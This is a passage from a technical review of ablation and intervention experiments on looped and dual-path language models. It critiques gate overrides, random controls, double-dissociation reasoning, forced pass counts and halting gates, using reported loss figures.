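| 5 carries in a row | 99 | 23 | 19 | 0 |
| 6 carries in a row | 97 | 27 | 15 | 0 |
| All 2,600 problems | 95.5 | 26.6 | 12.3 | 0.1 |

Shuffling did less harm than random replacement at every chain length, though Yu and colleagues wrongly describe it as the more harmful of the two on carry chains in one of their paper's summaries. With only 100 problems, the gap at five carries (23% against 19%) could easily be chance, but the gap over all four chain lengths together (26% against 15%) is too large to dismiss.

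Yu and colleagues suggest that a shuffled code often comes from another position in the same carry chain, so it is wrong but of the right kind. Another, simpler reason may be that shuffling leaves more codes unchanged than random replacement does. An answer has up to seven digits, and reordering seven codes at random leaves one in place on average, while a random draw from 30 codes restores the original only one time in 30. The model also tends to repeat a code along a carry chain, so swapping two positions may change nothing. In a long text, by contrast, the dual-path shuffle leaves almost no token with its own gates.

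The model still solved 12.3% of the problems with random codes, which contain no information about the problem. Guessing a six-digit answer would almost never succeed, so the rest of the network must be able to do some arithmetic without help from the codes. This makes it hard to fully accept that the collapse after removal proves, as they claim, that the codes carry the computation. Removal probably scored near zero partly because the "unknown" vector was itself disruptive, much as closing a gate everywhere does more than remove a path.

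The extrapolation problem affects the shuffled codes too. Most codes occur mainly at one or two positions in the answer, so a shuffle often puts a code where the model has rarely or never used it. Swapping codes between problems at the same position would avoid this, just as shuffling within a token type would for gates.

The drop from 95.5% to 26.6% also looks larger than it would if accuracy were measured per digit, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. If errors at seven digits were independent, 26.6% would correspond to getting about 83% of the digits right. Errors in a carry chain are not independent, but the calculation shows why these percentages can't be compared directly with a loss increase in nats per token.

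In larger models, the codes mattered much less. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned six language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Random codes lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 11.7 percentage points, and removing the codes' vectors lowered it by 3.4 to 17.4. Removal did more harm than random replacement in all six models. Yu and colleagues didn't report a shuffle on this task, so the results don't show how much accuracy the models would have kept if their codes had been preserved but put in the wrong places.

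## Overriding the gates of one kind of token

A gate shuffle disturbs every kind of token at once. To test whether particular tokens rely on the path they favour, Frey and colleagues overrode the gates of one kind of token and left the others as learned. They picked two groups by part of speech. They forced numbers and symbols, which they call arithmetic tokens, onto the wide path (g_d = 0, g_w = 1). They forced adjectives, adverbs, particles, pronouns and verbs, which favour the wide path, onto the deep path (g_d = 1, g_w = 0).

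They call the second group "function words", but linguists use that name for words such as "the", "of" and "and", and count verbs and adjectives as content words. "Wide-leaning words" would be more accurate. The arithmetic group also matches the deep-leaning tokens only loosely, because it includes numbers, which have only moderate deep shares, and leaves out punctuation and spaces, which lean deep as symbols do.

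### Damage compared with random tokens

Forcing the gates of almost any token harms the model, so for each override, Frey and colleagues also forced the gates of an equal number of random tokens in the same direction. The excess is the loss increase for the chosen group minus the increase for the random tokens. The table gives averages over 18 trained models, in nats per token.

| Override | GSM8K | TriviaQA | WikiText-103 |
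|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic tokens forced wide | 2.30 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Random tokens forced wide | 1.93 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Excess | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Wide-leaning words forced deep | 0.75 | 0.71 | 1.08 |
| Random tokens forced deep | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Excess | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

On GSM8K, the excess of 0.37 nats is 16% of the damage from forcing arithmetic tokens wide. The other 84% would have followed from forcing that many tokens of any kind. On WikiText-103, the excess is smaller in nats but is 39% of the damage. For the wide-leaning words, the excess is 3% of the damage on GSM8K, 8% on TriviaQA and 13% on WikiText-103.

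Forcing the wide-leaning words deep raised the loss slightly more on GSM8K than on TriviaQA. The claim in the paper's introduction that this override "hurts TriviaQA but not GSM8K" is true only of the excess.

The random tokens may include some arithmetic ones, since Frey and colleagues don't say they excluded them. In that case the excess understates the difference between arithmetic tokens and the rest. If a third of GSM8K's tokens were arithmetic and the effects were additive, the difference would be 0.37 / (2/3) = 0.56 nats, or 24% of the damage.

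A random control can overturn a conclusion. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with two kinds of layer. Removing the layers of one kind raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) less than removing the same number of randomly chosen layers did. Without the control, the increase could have been mistaken for evidence that this kind of layer was especially important.

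*Prune to Probe* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Its method briefly zeroes chosen neurons to test how stable a model's decision to stop reasoning is. It rejects any case in which zeroing random neurons also has a substantial effect, even if zeroing the chosen neurons has a much larger effect. By that rule, the 1.93-nat increase from random tokens would disqualify the GSM8K result. This seems too strict for gates, since forcing nearly any gate does some harm. But a model is badly disrupted after a 1.93-nat increase, so a further 0.37 is harder to interpret than it would be in a model working normally.

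### The significance test and the 18 models

On GSM8K, the increase for arithmetic tokens had a standard deviation of 0.35 nats across the 18 models, about as large as the excess. Frey and colleagues therefore compared the chosen and random tokens within each model, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

The test ranks the 18 excesses by absolute size, from 1 to 18, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative excesses separately. The two sums always total 171. If the type of token made no difference, each excess would be as likely to be negative as positive, and each sum would average 85.5. If all 18 were positive, the sums would be 171 and 0. Chance would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, once in 131,072 times.

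The arithmetic excesses on GSM8K and WikiText-103 both have p < 0.001. The evidence for the wide-leaning words is much weaker, with only p < 0.05 on TriviaQA and WikiText-103. In a two-sided test with 18 models, the smaller rank sum can be as high as 40 at p < 0.05, so eight models could show a negative excess if those eight were the smallest in magnitude (1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36). A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require p < 0.0083 for the six tests here. Without exact p-values, it's impossible to tell whether the two weaker results meet that threshold.

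Each of the 18 models has a different design, combining one of two compute budgets with a deep path that gets 25, 50 or 75% of the compute and runs two, three or four times. An effect that recurs across all of them is therefore unlikely to be specific to one design. But the relative widths of the two paths' feed-forward networks vary greatly between models. In one model, the effective width is 64 for the deep path and 11,968 for the wide path, so the deep path is little more than repeated attention. In two models the deep path's network is wider than the wide path's, and in two others the widths are equal.

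In those four models, a token forced deep can still use at least as many feed-forward weights as it would on the wide path. If the wide-leaning words rely on capacity, forcing them deep should do less harm in these models than in the other 14. Frey and colleagues report only averages, but the 18 separate excesses would be enough to check this.

### From extra damage to reliance on a path

Frey and colleagues conclude that routing choices are "functionally necessary for specific token types". They reason that losing the deep path does more damage on arithmetic tokens than on random ones, so arithmetic tokens must rely on it more. This assumes both sets got the same treatment, but the control matches only the number of tokens, and the override moves some gates much further than others.

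In the invented late layer from the shuffle example, "=" has a deep gate of 0.9 and a wide gate of 0.1, and "so" has the reverse. Forcing a token wide moves its pair of gates to (0, 1), a distance of

√(g_d² + (1 − g_w)²)

This is 1.27 for "=" and 0.14 for "so". The override nearly reverses the gates at "=" but hardly changes them at "so". It could therefore do more harm at "=" even if the deep path's update there were useless.

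On GSM8K, overriding the gates of arithmetic tokens did 19% more damage than overriding those of random tokens. Gate movement would explain the whole excess if arithmetic gates moved 19% further on average and damage is proportional to distance, or if they moved 9% further and damage grows with the square of the distance. Such differences can easily arise. For example, if half of all tokens had the gates of "=" and half had those of "so", the gates in a group with 62% of its tokens like "=" would move 19% further than average. On WikiText-103, the difference would have to be 63% or 28%, so gate movement is less likely to explain that whole excess.

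Arithmetic tokens may also be fragile for reasons unrelated to either path. The model uses the hidden state at one token to predict the next, so overriding the gates at "=" affects the prediction of the result. In GSM8K, many of these predictions require only copying, because the solutions repeat their calculations in special brackets, as in "$15 + $3 = $<<15+3=18>>18". A nearly certain prediction can worsen more than one that was already poor, and random tokens probably include fewer of these easy predictions.

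The excess therefore probably does not measure reasoning. The 18 models solve only 7 to 14% of GSM8K problems, and the loss measures how well they predict the text of worked solutions. WikiText-103 involves very little calculation, yet the excess makes up a larger share of the damage there. Its numbers are mostly dates and quantities, and it marks headings with equals signs, which count as arithmetic tokens here.

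Forcing arithmetic tokens deep would help test whether they are fragile under any override. If they are, forcing them deep should also do more harm than forcing random tokens deep, but if they specifically rely on the deep path, it should do less. The matching test for wide-leaning words is to force them wide. Frey and colleagues report neither test. The results would need careful interpretation, because moving a token towards the path it favours usually changes its gates less, and that alone could make the override look harmless.

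### Double dissociation

The excesses resemble a double dissociation, a pattern that neuropsychologists use to argue that two abilities depend on separate parts of the mind or brain. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Hans-Lukas Teuber. Damage to the temporal lobes can impair a patient's ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. However, both abilities might depend on the temporal lobes, and sight might simply be easier to disrupt. Teuber proposed looking for another patient, with damage elsewhere, who had trouble with touch but not with sight, because a difference in vulnerability couldn't explain both cases.

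In a well-known example from memory research, the patient HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory after surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, but he could still repeat six digits. This fitted the dominant theory of the 1960s, in which information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. The patient KF, who had a severe head injury, could repeat only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. The psychologist Tim Shallice recalled calling the case "theoretically impossible" when he first heard of it. Together, the two cases shifted support towards theories with a separate route into long-term memory.

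Shallice later showed that the pattern needs a careful definition. Suppose a single system handles both reading and spelling, each scored out of 100. Mild damage leaves scores of 95 for reading and 60 for spelling, while severe damage leaves 5 and 10. One patient reads better than they spell and the other spells better than they read, but they differ only in the amount of damage. To rule this out, one patient must read better than the other but spell worse, whereas here the mildly damaged patient does better at both.

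Even a true crossover has other explanations. Davies describes a system in which two modules each contribute to both tasks, but to different degrees. Partial damage to each module can then mainly affect a different task, although neither task has its own module. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) present a single-route neural network that shows apparent double dissociations, which they attribute to extremes of ordinary variation in its performance.

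In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) object that a single process can produce a double dissociation. They also reject the assumption that each manipulation affects only one process. They propose looking instead for a reversed association, in which scores on two tasks change in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others.

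Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) explain in *Beyond Existence* that if both scores depend on one quantity, p, and each score either only rises or only falls as p increases, the two scores must always change in the same direction or always in opposite directions. A reversed association therefore requires more than one process, but it can occur even when one process completely determines the other. For example, if a score is p_1 + p_2, and p_2 always equals −p_1², the score is p_1 − p_1², which rises until p_1 reaches 0.5 and then falls.

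### How far the gate overrides meet the standard

The excesses cross over when the two overrides are treated as injuries and GSM8K and TriviaQA as the tasks. Forcing arithmetic tokens wide causes the larger excess on GSM8K (0.37 against 0.02), and forcing wide-leaning words deep causes the larger excess on TriviaQA (0.06 against 0.00).

The loss increases cross over more sharply before the control is subtracted, but the loss increases for random tokens cross over too. Forcing random tokens wide raised the loss more than forcing them deep on GSM8K (1.93 against 0.73) and less on TriviaQA (0.14 against 0.65). This counts as a reversed association, since both overrides raise both losses compared with the learned gates. Because the tokens were random, this crossover can't be due to a special need of arithmetic tokens or wide-leaning words.

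The likely cause is the number of tokens forced. A patient has the same injury in both tests, but overriding arithmetic tokens affects many tokens in GSM8K and few in TriviaQA. Dividing the random-token damage by the damage from forcing every token wide in the 483-million-parameter model gives a rough estimate of the share of tokens forced. If damage is proportional to the number of forced tokens, about 36% of the tokens in GSM8K are arithmetic, compared with 4% in TriviaQA.

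TriviaQA has so few arithmetic tokens that overriding their gates could do little more harm than overriding those of random tokens. If it did 19% more harm, as on GSM8K, the excess would be only 0.03 nats. The reported excess rounds to 0.00, so the small number of arithmetic tokens explains most of the difference from GSM8K, but perhaps not all of it.

The wide-leaning words are the weaker half of the crossover. Their excesses on TriviaQA and GSM8K differ by 0.04 nats, or about 4% in the geometric mean probability of the correct tokens. Frey and colleagues tested whether each excess differs from zero. One significant and one non-significant result don't show that the two excesses differ from each other, which would need a separate test.

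Such a test can fail even when the main effect is large. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports that ablating heads selected for a copying task raised the loss on that task by 0.412 nats, more than ablating any of 1,000 random selections did. But it also raised the loss on an arithmetic task by about 0.27 nats. The difference between the two increases, 0.139 nats, fell between the 5th and 95th percentiles for random selections (−0.130 and 0.163).

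Comparing damage between datasets also requires a common scale. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, tried to test whether language models' comprehension and production could fail separately, but withdrew the result. A few extreme values dominated the damage, so the comparison depended on how the damage was scaled. Both scores also contained the log-probability of the same target, which made them appear linked. Comparing an excess of 0.06 on TriviaQA with one of 0.02 on GSM8K has the same scaling problem, which can be avoided by comparing two overrides on the same dataset.

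Global overrides treat every token alike, so the number of arithmetic tokens doesn't matter, and they produced no such crossover. Closing the wide path did more damage than closing the deep path on both TriviaQA and GSM8K, though the margin on GSM8K was small.

Neuropsychologists also assume that an injury only removes something. Overriding a gate strengthens the remaining path as well, so the extra damage could come from that strengthening.

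In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer crossed pattern in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They identified the 0.1% of neurons most important for each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They then replaced those neurons' activations with values from an altered version of the problem while the model did a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points if the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 if they didn't. The pattern held for all four domains, and the set of neurons stayed the same whichever task the model was doing.

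The gate overrides fall well short of establishing a double dissociation between reasoning and recall. They provide good evidence that forcing arithmetic tokens wide does more harm than forcing random tokens wide on two of the three datasets, but only weak evidence for the opposite pattern in wide-leaning words.

### A control matched on gate movement

A better control would match how much the override changes each token, as well as how many tokens it changes. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) puts the general question as how much of an effect would follow from any equally large perturbation in the same place. For a token forced wide, the change in a layer's output is

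Δy = (1 − g_d − g_w) x − g_d D_d + (1 − g_w) D_w

Dividing the length of Δy by the length of the normal output y gives a relative change. In the earlier two-entry example, forcing the token wide moves the output from (1.8, 1.52) to (3, 1), a relative change of 0.56. The relative change is a better measure than the distance between gates because it accounts for the sizes of the updates and the effect of the input scale.

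The experimenter would run the model once with its learned gates and calculate this change for every token and layer. They would then pair each arithmetic token with a token of another type from the same text that has a similar change in the early, middle and late layers. Many of the partners would probably be punctuation, which also uses the deep path more. Forcing the partners onto the wide path would give the new control. Pairing tokens with a similar loss at the next token as well would account for the easily copied calculations.

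*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) describes a similar procedure for neurons. Each target neuron gets a partner in the same layer whose average activation is within 10% of its own, or the closest available if none qualifies. The study makes 20 independent draws and reports how closely the controls match. If close partners are scarce, the experimenter could match the total instead. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random features to a control set until their combined contribution is about as long as that of the target features. This would also work for tokens, but the two sets might then contain different numbers of tokens.

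If forcing the partners wide did as much harm as forcing the arithmetic tokens wide, arithmetic would not be special. The gates could still be a good guide to reliance, because a token with a large deep gate has more of its deep update to lose. If forcing the arithmetic tokens wide still did more harm, it would suggest that they are unusually sensitive to this override. To check whether they are sensitive to losing the deep path in particular, the experimenter could take arithmetic tokens in layers where both their gates are near 0.5 and force them wide in one run and deep in another. Both overrides move the gates by about the same distance, 0.71, so a greater loss when forced wide would be hard to attribute to how far the gates moved.

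## Forcing a fixed number of iterations

Gate overrides change how much of a path's output enters the layer. An experimenter can also leave the learned gates in place and run the deep path more or fewer times than in training. The weights stay fixed, and the same forced iteration count applies to every token in every layer.

### One to ten passes through the deep path

Frey and colleagues trained their 483-million-parameter model with four passes and then ran it with one to ten. The table gives the loss increases in nats per token.

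| Passes | GSM8K | TriviaQA | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.65 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 4 (as trained) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Removing one pass raises the loss only slightly, but each further removal raises it by more. On GSM8K, going from four passes to three adds 0.07 nats, going to two adds another 0.44, and going to one adds another 0.93. Running a single pass still raises the loss far less than closing the deep gate in every layer, which adds 5.43 nats on GSM8K. With one pass, the model still has both paths and its learned gates, and its losses of 3.6 to 5.8 nats are well below those estimated for a table of token frequencies.

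If the loop mainly served reasoning, forcing a single pass should hurt GSM8K most. It does relative to the original loss, which rises 67% on GSM8K, compared with 60% on WikiText-103 and 40% on TriviaQA, but GSM8K has the smallest increase in nats. Forcing the number of iterations therefore doesn't show whether arithmetic text relies more on iteration than other text does.

Every pass after the fourth makes the predictions worse. Frey and colleagues describe diminishing returns past the trained number of passes, but their table shows no gains there. They list the decline as a limitation and say it is expected in a model that always ran the same number of passes in training.

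### The step router at other counts

The step router mixes the states after each pass, so changing the number of passes also changes the mixture. If the router's outputs q_k stay the same, adding a K-th pass changes the path's output by

h_deep(K) − h_deep(K − 1) = π_K (h^(K) − h^(K−1)), where π_K = (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2) … (1 − q_(K−1))

Here π_K is the weight left over for the last state. In the earlier worked example, the second entry of the state was 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 after the four passes, and π_K was 0.2. Dropping the fourth pass moves its weight to the third state, so the path's output falls by 0.2 × (3 − 2.5) = 0.1, from 2.2 to 2.1.

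The small increase at three passes could therefore mean either that the fourth pass hardly changes the state, or that it changes the state a lot but has little weight in the mixture. Recording π_4 would show which explanation is correct.

However, the router's outputs may change, because one of its inputs is the pass number divided by K − 1. With four passes, this input is 1/3, 2/3 and 1 after the first three passes. If the code recalculates it for a forced count of two, the router receives a 1 after the first pass, a value it received only after the third pass in training. If the code keeps the old values, the outputs stay the same within a layer, and forcing two passes is exactly equivalent to freezing the state after the second pass, which would be a much cleaner test. At a forced count of one, the choice makes no difference because the only state gets all the weight.

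Forcing more than four passes causes further problems. The router has to produce a q_4, which it never needed in training because the fourth state took the leftover weight. Each pass also has its own learned gain, and training produced only four. The experimenter could reuse the fourth gain for the extra passes or give them the untrained starting value of about 0.0009. With the starting value, the extra passes would do almost nothing, so the rise in loss would have to come from the router.

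Frey and colleagues don't say which gain or step values they used. The results for one to three passes are still fairly easy to interpret, but those for five to ten could reflect untrained router outputs as much as a loop that drifts off course. The leftover weight also shrinks with each pass, which may be why the loss rises so slowly.

### Three changes in one cut

Researchers often judge whether a looped model uses its depth by removing passes and plotting the loss. Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) object in *Beyond Depth Truncation* that this changes three things at once: how many times a block is applied, how much distinct computation the model does, and how well the output head, which turns hidden states into predictions, fits the states it receives. They try to separate the three with their Depth Control Protocol.

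They developed it on Sona, their own mathematics model with 543 million parameters. Sona has 16 ordinary layers followed by two looped blocks, A and B, which each run four times. A learned signal indicates which iteration the block is on. In the table, A1 means block A with the signal for iteration 1. The losses are averages over the solutions in 200 mathematics documents that were not in Sona's training data.

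| Run | Applications | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | A1 A2 A3 A4 B5 B6 B7 B8 | 1.22 |
| First one | A1 | 2.64 |
| First two | A1 A2 | 2.42 |
| First four | A1 A2 A3 A4 | 2.12 |
| Repeat the first | A1 eight times | 1.96 |
| Repeat the second | A1, then A2 seven times | 1.95 |
| Repeat the fourth | A1 A2 A3, then A4 five times | 2.00 |
| Last one | B8 | 2.44 |
| Last two | B7 B8 | 1.94 |
| Last four | B5 B6 B7 B8 | 2.36 |

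The repeat control always uses eight applications and varies only how many different iterations they include. The suffix control runs the last applications instead of the first, to check whether only the number of applications matters. Something else evidently matters too, since four applications of block B did worse than two.

The third control refits the model's temperature, T. Dividing all of a model's token scores by T before converting them to probabilities makes it less confident if T is above 1 and more confident if T is below 1. A model that gives one token 95% and another 5% would give them about 88% and 12% at a temperature of 1.45. Dau and colleagues found the best T for each number of applications, which was 1.45 after one application and 0.91 after all eight, so the shortened model was badly overconfident. Refitting lowered its loss from 2.64 to 2.26, and the full model's only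 from 1.22 to 1.20.

Cutting Sona from eight applications to one raises its loss by 1.4251 nats. Dau and colleagues divide this gap into three steps:

| Component | Runs compared | Nats | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of applications | A1 once, A1 eight times | 0.6831 | 47.9% |
| Distinct iterations | A1 eight times, A1 to A4 with A4 repeated | −0.0392 | −2.8% |
| Composition of the two blocks | A1 to A4 with A4 repeated, full model | 0.7812 | 54.8% |
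| Total | A1 once, full model | 1.4251 | 100% |

The steps must add up to the total because each starts from the run where the previous one ended. Calibration is a separate measurement that overlaps with all three steps. Refitting the temperature T at both ends shrinks the gap to 1.0599 nats, so Dau and colleagues attribute 25.6% of the original gap to the output head's poor fit. They treat this as a lower bound because a single temperature can correct only one kind of misfit.

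They argue that the order of the steps matters because going from A1 alone to A1 A2 A3 A4 would change both the number of applications and the number of distinct iterations. When they tried such a route on another version of Sona, the share labelled "distinct" rose from −1.6% to 88.7%. They acknowledge that their own last step also changes two things, since it adds block B as well as more iterations.

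### Are repeated passes real computation?

Dau and colleagues conclude that looping adds almost nothing to Sona's predictions, and that the usual test exaggerates the effect of depth by about a factor of two. That conclusion depends on a narrow meaning of "distinct". Running A1 eight times and running A1 to A4 with A4 repeated both apply the same weights eight times, each time to the previous output. As described, the two runs differ only in the iteration signal. The −2.8% is good evidence that Sona gets no benefit from those signals within block A, but it is little evidence of whether the repeated passes are useful.

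Other results from the same experiment suggest that they are. Running block A once, twice, four times and eight times gives losses of 2.64, 2.42, 2.12 and about 2.0. Dau and colleagues attribute the benefit of extra applications to the hidden state becoming more like those the output head was trained on. This may well be part of the explanation, but overconfidence can't be all of it, because the loss still falls from 2.26 to 1.85 between one and four applications when T is refitted each time.

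A looped model computes in depth by applying the same weights to a changed state. Dau and colleagues accept this for Huginn, which has a single looped block, and say that the number of times the block is applied and the amount of distinct computation are the same variable. They also found that Sona's fourth update was almost at right angles to its first, with a cosine of 0.06, so the passes don't just keep pushing the state in one direction.

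Training one new output head on the states after one pass of block A, and another on the states after eight, would better separate the two explanations. If the gap nearly disappeared, the extra passes had mainly been putting the state into a form the original head could use. If most of the gap remained, they had added information needed for the prediction.

### Other checkpoints and models without loops

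The pattern held at two other stages of Sona's training. In a pretraining checkpoint, the shares were 42.3% for applications, 0.5% for distinct iterations and 57.1% for composition. The calibration share, which overlaps with these, was 32.4%. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the shares for applications, distinct iterations and composition were 39.2%, −0.14% and 60.9%. The share for distinct iterations stays near zero but changes sign between checkpoints, even though its 95% confidence interval excludes zero in both the first checkpoint (−3.2% to −2.4%) and the pretraining checkpoint (0.4% to 0.6%). These intervals reflect only the choice of documents, and differences between checkpoints are evidently larger. All three checkpoints come from the same line of training, so they are not independent replications.

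Dau and colleagues also tested two ordinary 28-layer transformers, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B. They ran the first few layers and then repeated the last of these until they had applied 28 layers in total. On mathematical text, the share for applications was −35.9% and −39.9%, so repeating a layer was worse than stopping early. For example, stopping after 14 layers of Qwen2.5-Math gave a loss of 9.44, while repeating the 14th layer gave 15.12.

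They take the change of sign as evidence that Sona's result isn't an artefact of the procedure. But they also say that repeating a layer in an ordinary transformer creates a different model, because each layer learned to do one job at one position. The contrast shows that Sona tolerates repetition and ordinary transformers don't. We would also expect this if Sona's repeated passes did useful work.

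The calibration problem also occurs in ordinary transformers. On general text, Qwen2.5-Math was well calibrated with all its layers (T = 1.03) but needed a temperature of 1.91 when it ran only four layers. Refitting the temperature removed 16.5% of the loss gap. On mathematical text it removed only 3.3%, so the size of the correction depends on the text as well as the model.

### Training with a varying number of passes

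Sona's overconfidence rose sharply when Dau and colleagues cut the number of applications from eight to four, but further cuts barely changed it. In the checkpoint they used for a training experiment, the best temperature was 1.02 at eight applications and between 1.44 and 1.47 at four, two and one. The output head had trained only with eight applications and was well calibrated only at that depth.

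They continued training this checkpoint for 1,000 steps in three ways, with the same data and random seed. One copy always ran eight applications. Another drew a random number of iterations for each block separately, and a third drew a random total from one to eight and ran that many applications from the start.

| Version | Loss gap between one and eight applications | Calibration share | Calibration in nats |
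|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 1.396 | 29.9% | 0.42 |
| Always eight | 1.393 | 27.3% | 0.38 |
| Random within each block | 0.788 | 34.0% | 0.27 |
| Random total from one to eight | 0.122 | 5.1% | 0.01 |

Training with a randomly drawn total number of iterations nearly eliminated the calibration problem. The same amount of training at a fixed depth barely improved it by the measure that Dau and colleagues use, the calibration share. They explain that the model always ran both blocks during this training, so it never practised stopping inside the first one, as the test requires. In nats, however, the calibration component fell by about a third, and the share rose because the total gap fell by a larger proportion.

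The loss after one application dropped from 2.84 to 1.70 in those 1,000 steps. Most of the damage from cutting Sona to one application therefore came from never having trained it that way. The same training also raised the full model's loss from 1.44 to 1.58. The experiment used a single random seed and an undertrained model, so both figures could change with longer training.

A second experiment compared three training schedules over 6,000 steps. The gap between one and eight applications was 1.30 nats in a model trained always with eight, 0.06 in one trained with a number drawn from one to eight, and 1.23 in one trained with a number drawn from five to eight. Varying the depth in training therefore hardly helped at a depth outside the training range. In the fixed-depth model, the calibration share grew from about zero at step 1,500 to 23.5% at step 6,000, so the output head became more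 specialised.

Frey and colleagues always trained their model with four passes, so it was never trained with the other pass counts in their table. This probably accounts for part of the 1.44 nats at one pass on GSM8K. Repeating the test after briefly training the model with one to four passes would show how much.

Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, was trained with varying numbers of passes from the beginning. Its designers drew a new number for each training step, with an average of 32. Dau and colleagues measured its loss as 2.99 after one pass, 1.59 after four, 1.24 after eight and 1.15 after sixteen. The best temperature stayed between 0.94 and 0.99 at every pass count, and refitting it explained none of the gap in loss. Huginn therefore provides much better evidence than Sona that a looped model can benefit from many passes, although the two models differ in size, data and design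 as well as in training schedule.

Going from 16 passes to 32 changed Huginn's loss by only 0.0018 nats. By pass 16, its state has nearly stopped changing. When Dau and colleagues added a small amount of noise to the state, each pass shrank the noise by about 11%, so only about 16% of it would remain after 16 passes. In Sona, each pass amplified the noise by about 7%. Training Sona with random depths barely changed this, lowering the growth to 5%, so varying the number of passes during training doesn't by itself make a loop settle.

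The gated recurrent transformer was also trained with a varying number of passes, drawn uniformly from one to six. Hegazy and colleagues report validation losses of 3.77 after one pass, 3.14 after two and 2.68 after six. Because training included stopping after each of these numbers of passes, the 1.09-nat gap between one pass and six is a fairer measure of the extra passes' contribution than Sona's original gap.

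The loss curve is nearly flat beyond six passes, with losses of 2.69 at eight passes, 2.72 at ten and 2.74 at twelve. Doubling the trained maximum from six passes to twelve raises the loss by 0.06 nats, compared with 0.09 to 0.22 for doubling the dual-path model's four passes to eight. Varied training can't fully explain the small increase, because the model was never trained on more than six passes. Its gates probably help by letting through only a small part of each late update, as they already do on the sixth pass.

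### Does the dual-path model meet the protocol's conditions?

Dau and colleagues set five conditions for their protocol. The dual-path model meets some of them only in part.

| Condition | Dual-path model |
|---|---|
| The loop applies the same weights every time | Met within each layer, except that every pass has its own gain |
| Each application keeps its original iteration index | Unclear, because Frey and colleagues don't say how they set the router's step values |
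| No early exit or halting rule changes the model's behaviour after a cut | Met only in part, since all passes run but the last state takes the leftover weight |
| The model has at least two different looped blocks | Not met within a layer, which has one loop |
| The score is precise enough to show small effects | Met, since cross-entropy averages over many tokens |

The fourth condition matters only for the composition component. Without a second block, two components remain. An experimenter could compare one pass with four passes that all use the first gain, then compare those four with the normal four passes. The second comparison would show whether the separate gains matter but, as in Sona, not whether the repeated passes do.

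The dual-path model has 16 loops with different weights, one in each layer, but they don't satisfy the fourth condition. Attention, gates and a wide path operate alongside each loop, and a forced count shortens all 16 loops at once. Running only the first few loops would remove whole layers, including their wide paths, so it wouldn't test the deep path alone.

The experimenter would keep the router's step values as they were in training to meet the second and third conditions. Reducing the number of passes would then freeze the state after the chosen pass and change nothing else within the layer. Forcing more than four passes can't be as clean, because the extra passes have no trained gain or router output.

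Refitting the temperature works for any model and would need only one extra number for each forced count. It would correct less of the error in the dual-path model, however, because a temperature adjusts the final scores and can't repair errors that build up between layers. Sona's loops come at the end and feed the output head, while the first 15 loops in the dual-path model each feed another layer, which was also trained on the result of four passes.

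### When a halting gate also shapes training

Forced counts can help diagnose models that learn when to stop. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, point out that a learned halting gate usually has two jobs. It chooses the pass after which the model gives its answer, and it determines how strongly training corrects the prediction at each pass. The usual training objective is

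L = Σ_t q_t ℓ_t + β KL(q ‖ π)

Here q_t is the gate's probability of stopping after pass t, ℓ_t is the loss of the prediction made there, and the last term keeps q close to a chosen distribution π. If the gate gives a pass little probability, training does little to improve the prediction at that pass. A poor result could therefore occur because the model stopped at the wrong time or because it had no good state to stop at.

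To separate the two, Popescu and colleagues replaced q with fixed weights, the same for every input. They trained small looped models, which could make up to six passes, on problems of up to ten operations in arithmetic modulo 23. One set of weights started at 0.3 and fell by 30% with each pass, and the last pass got the remainder. These models had no gate, so they stopped once the highest-scoring answer led the next by a large enough margin. The table shows the average number of passes needed to reach a given accuracy, over three training runs.

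| Training and stopping rule | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, stop on a clear lead | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Learned linear gate | 2.80 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Learned two-layer gate | 3.58 | Not reached | Not reached |

In one pair of models, forcing all six passes gave 100% accuracy after training with fixed weights but only 76.1% after training with a gate, so stopping at the wrong time wasn't the only problem. Popescu and colleagues then froze trained models and fitted new gates to them. The new gates worked well on a model trained with fixed weights, but did no better than the original gate on a model that had trained with one. Since the gates could learn a good stopping rule, the weakness was mainly in the states produced by training the model and gate together.

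The results were closer in larger models. Popescu and colleagues tested the 1.4- and 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro models, looped language models that Zhu and colleagues trained with up to four passes and a halting gate. They compared the gate with the best simple rule on six benchmarks for each model. The rule was more accurate in five of the twelve cases and used fewer passes in seven, but it did both in only three. Several accuracy differences were a few tenths of a point in single runs.

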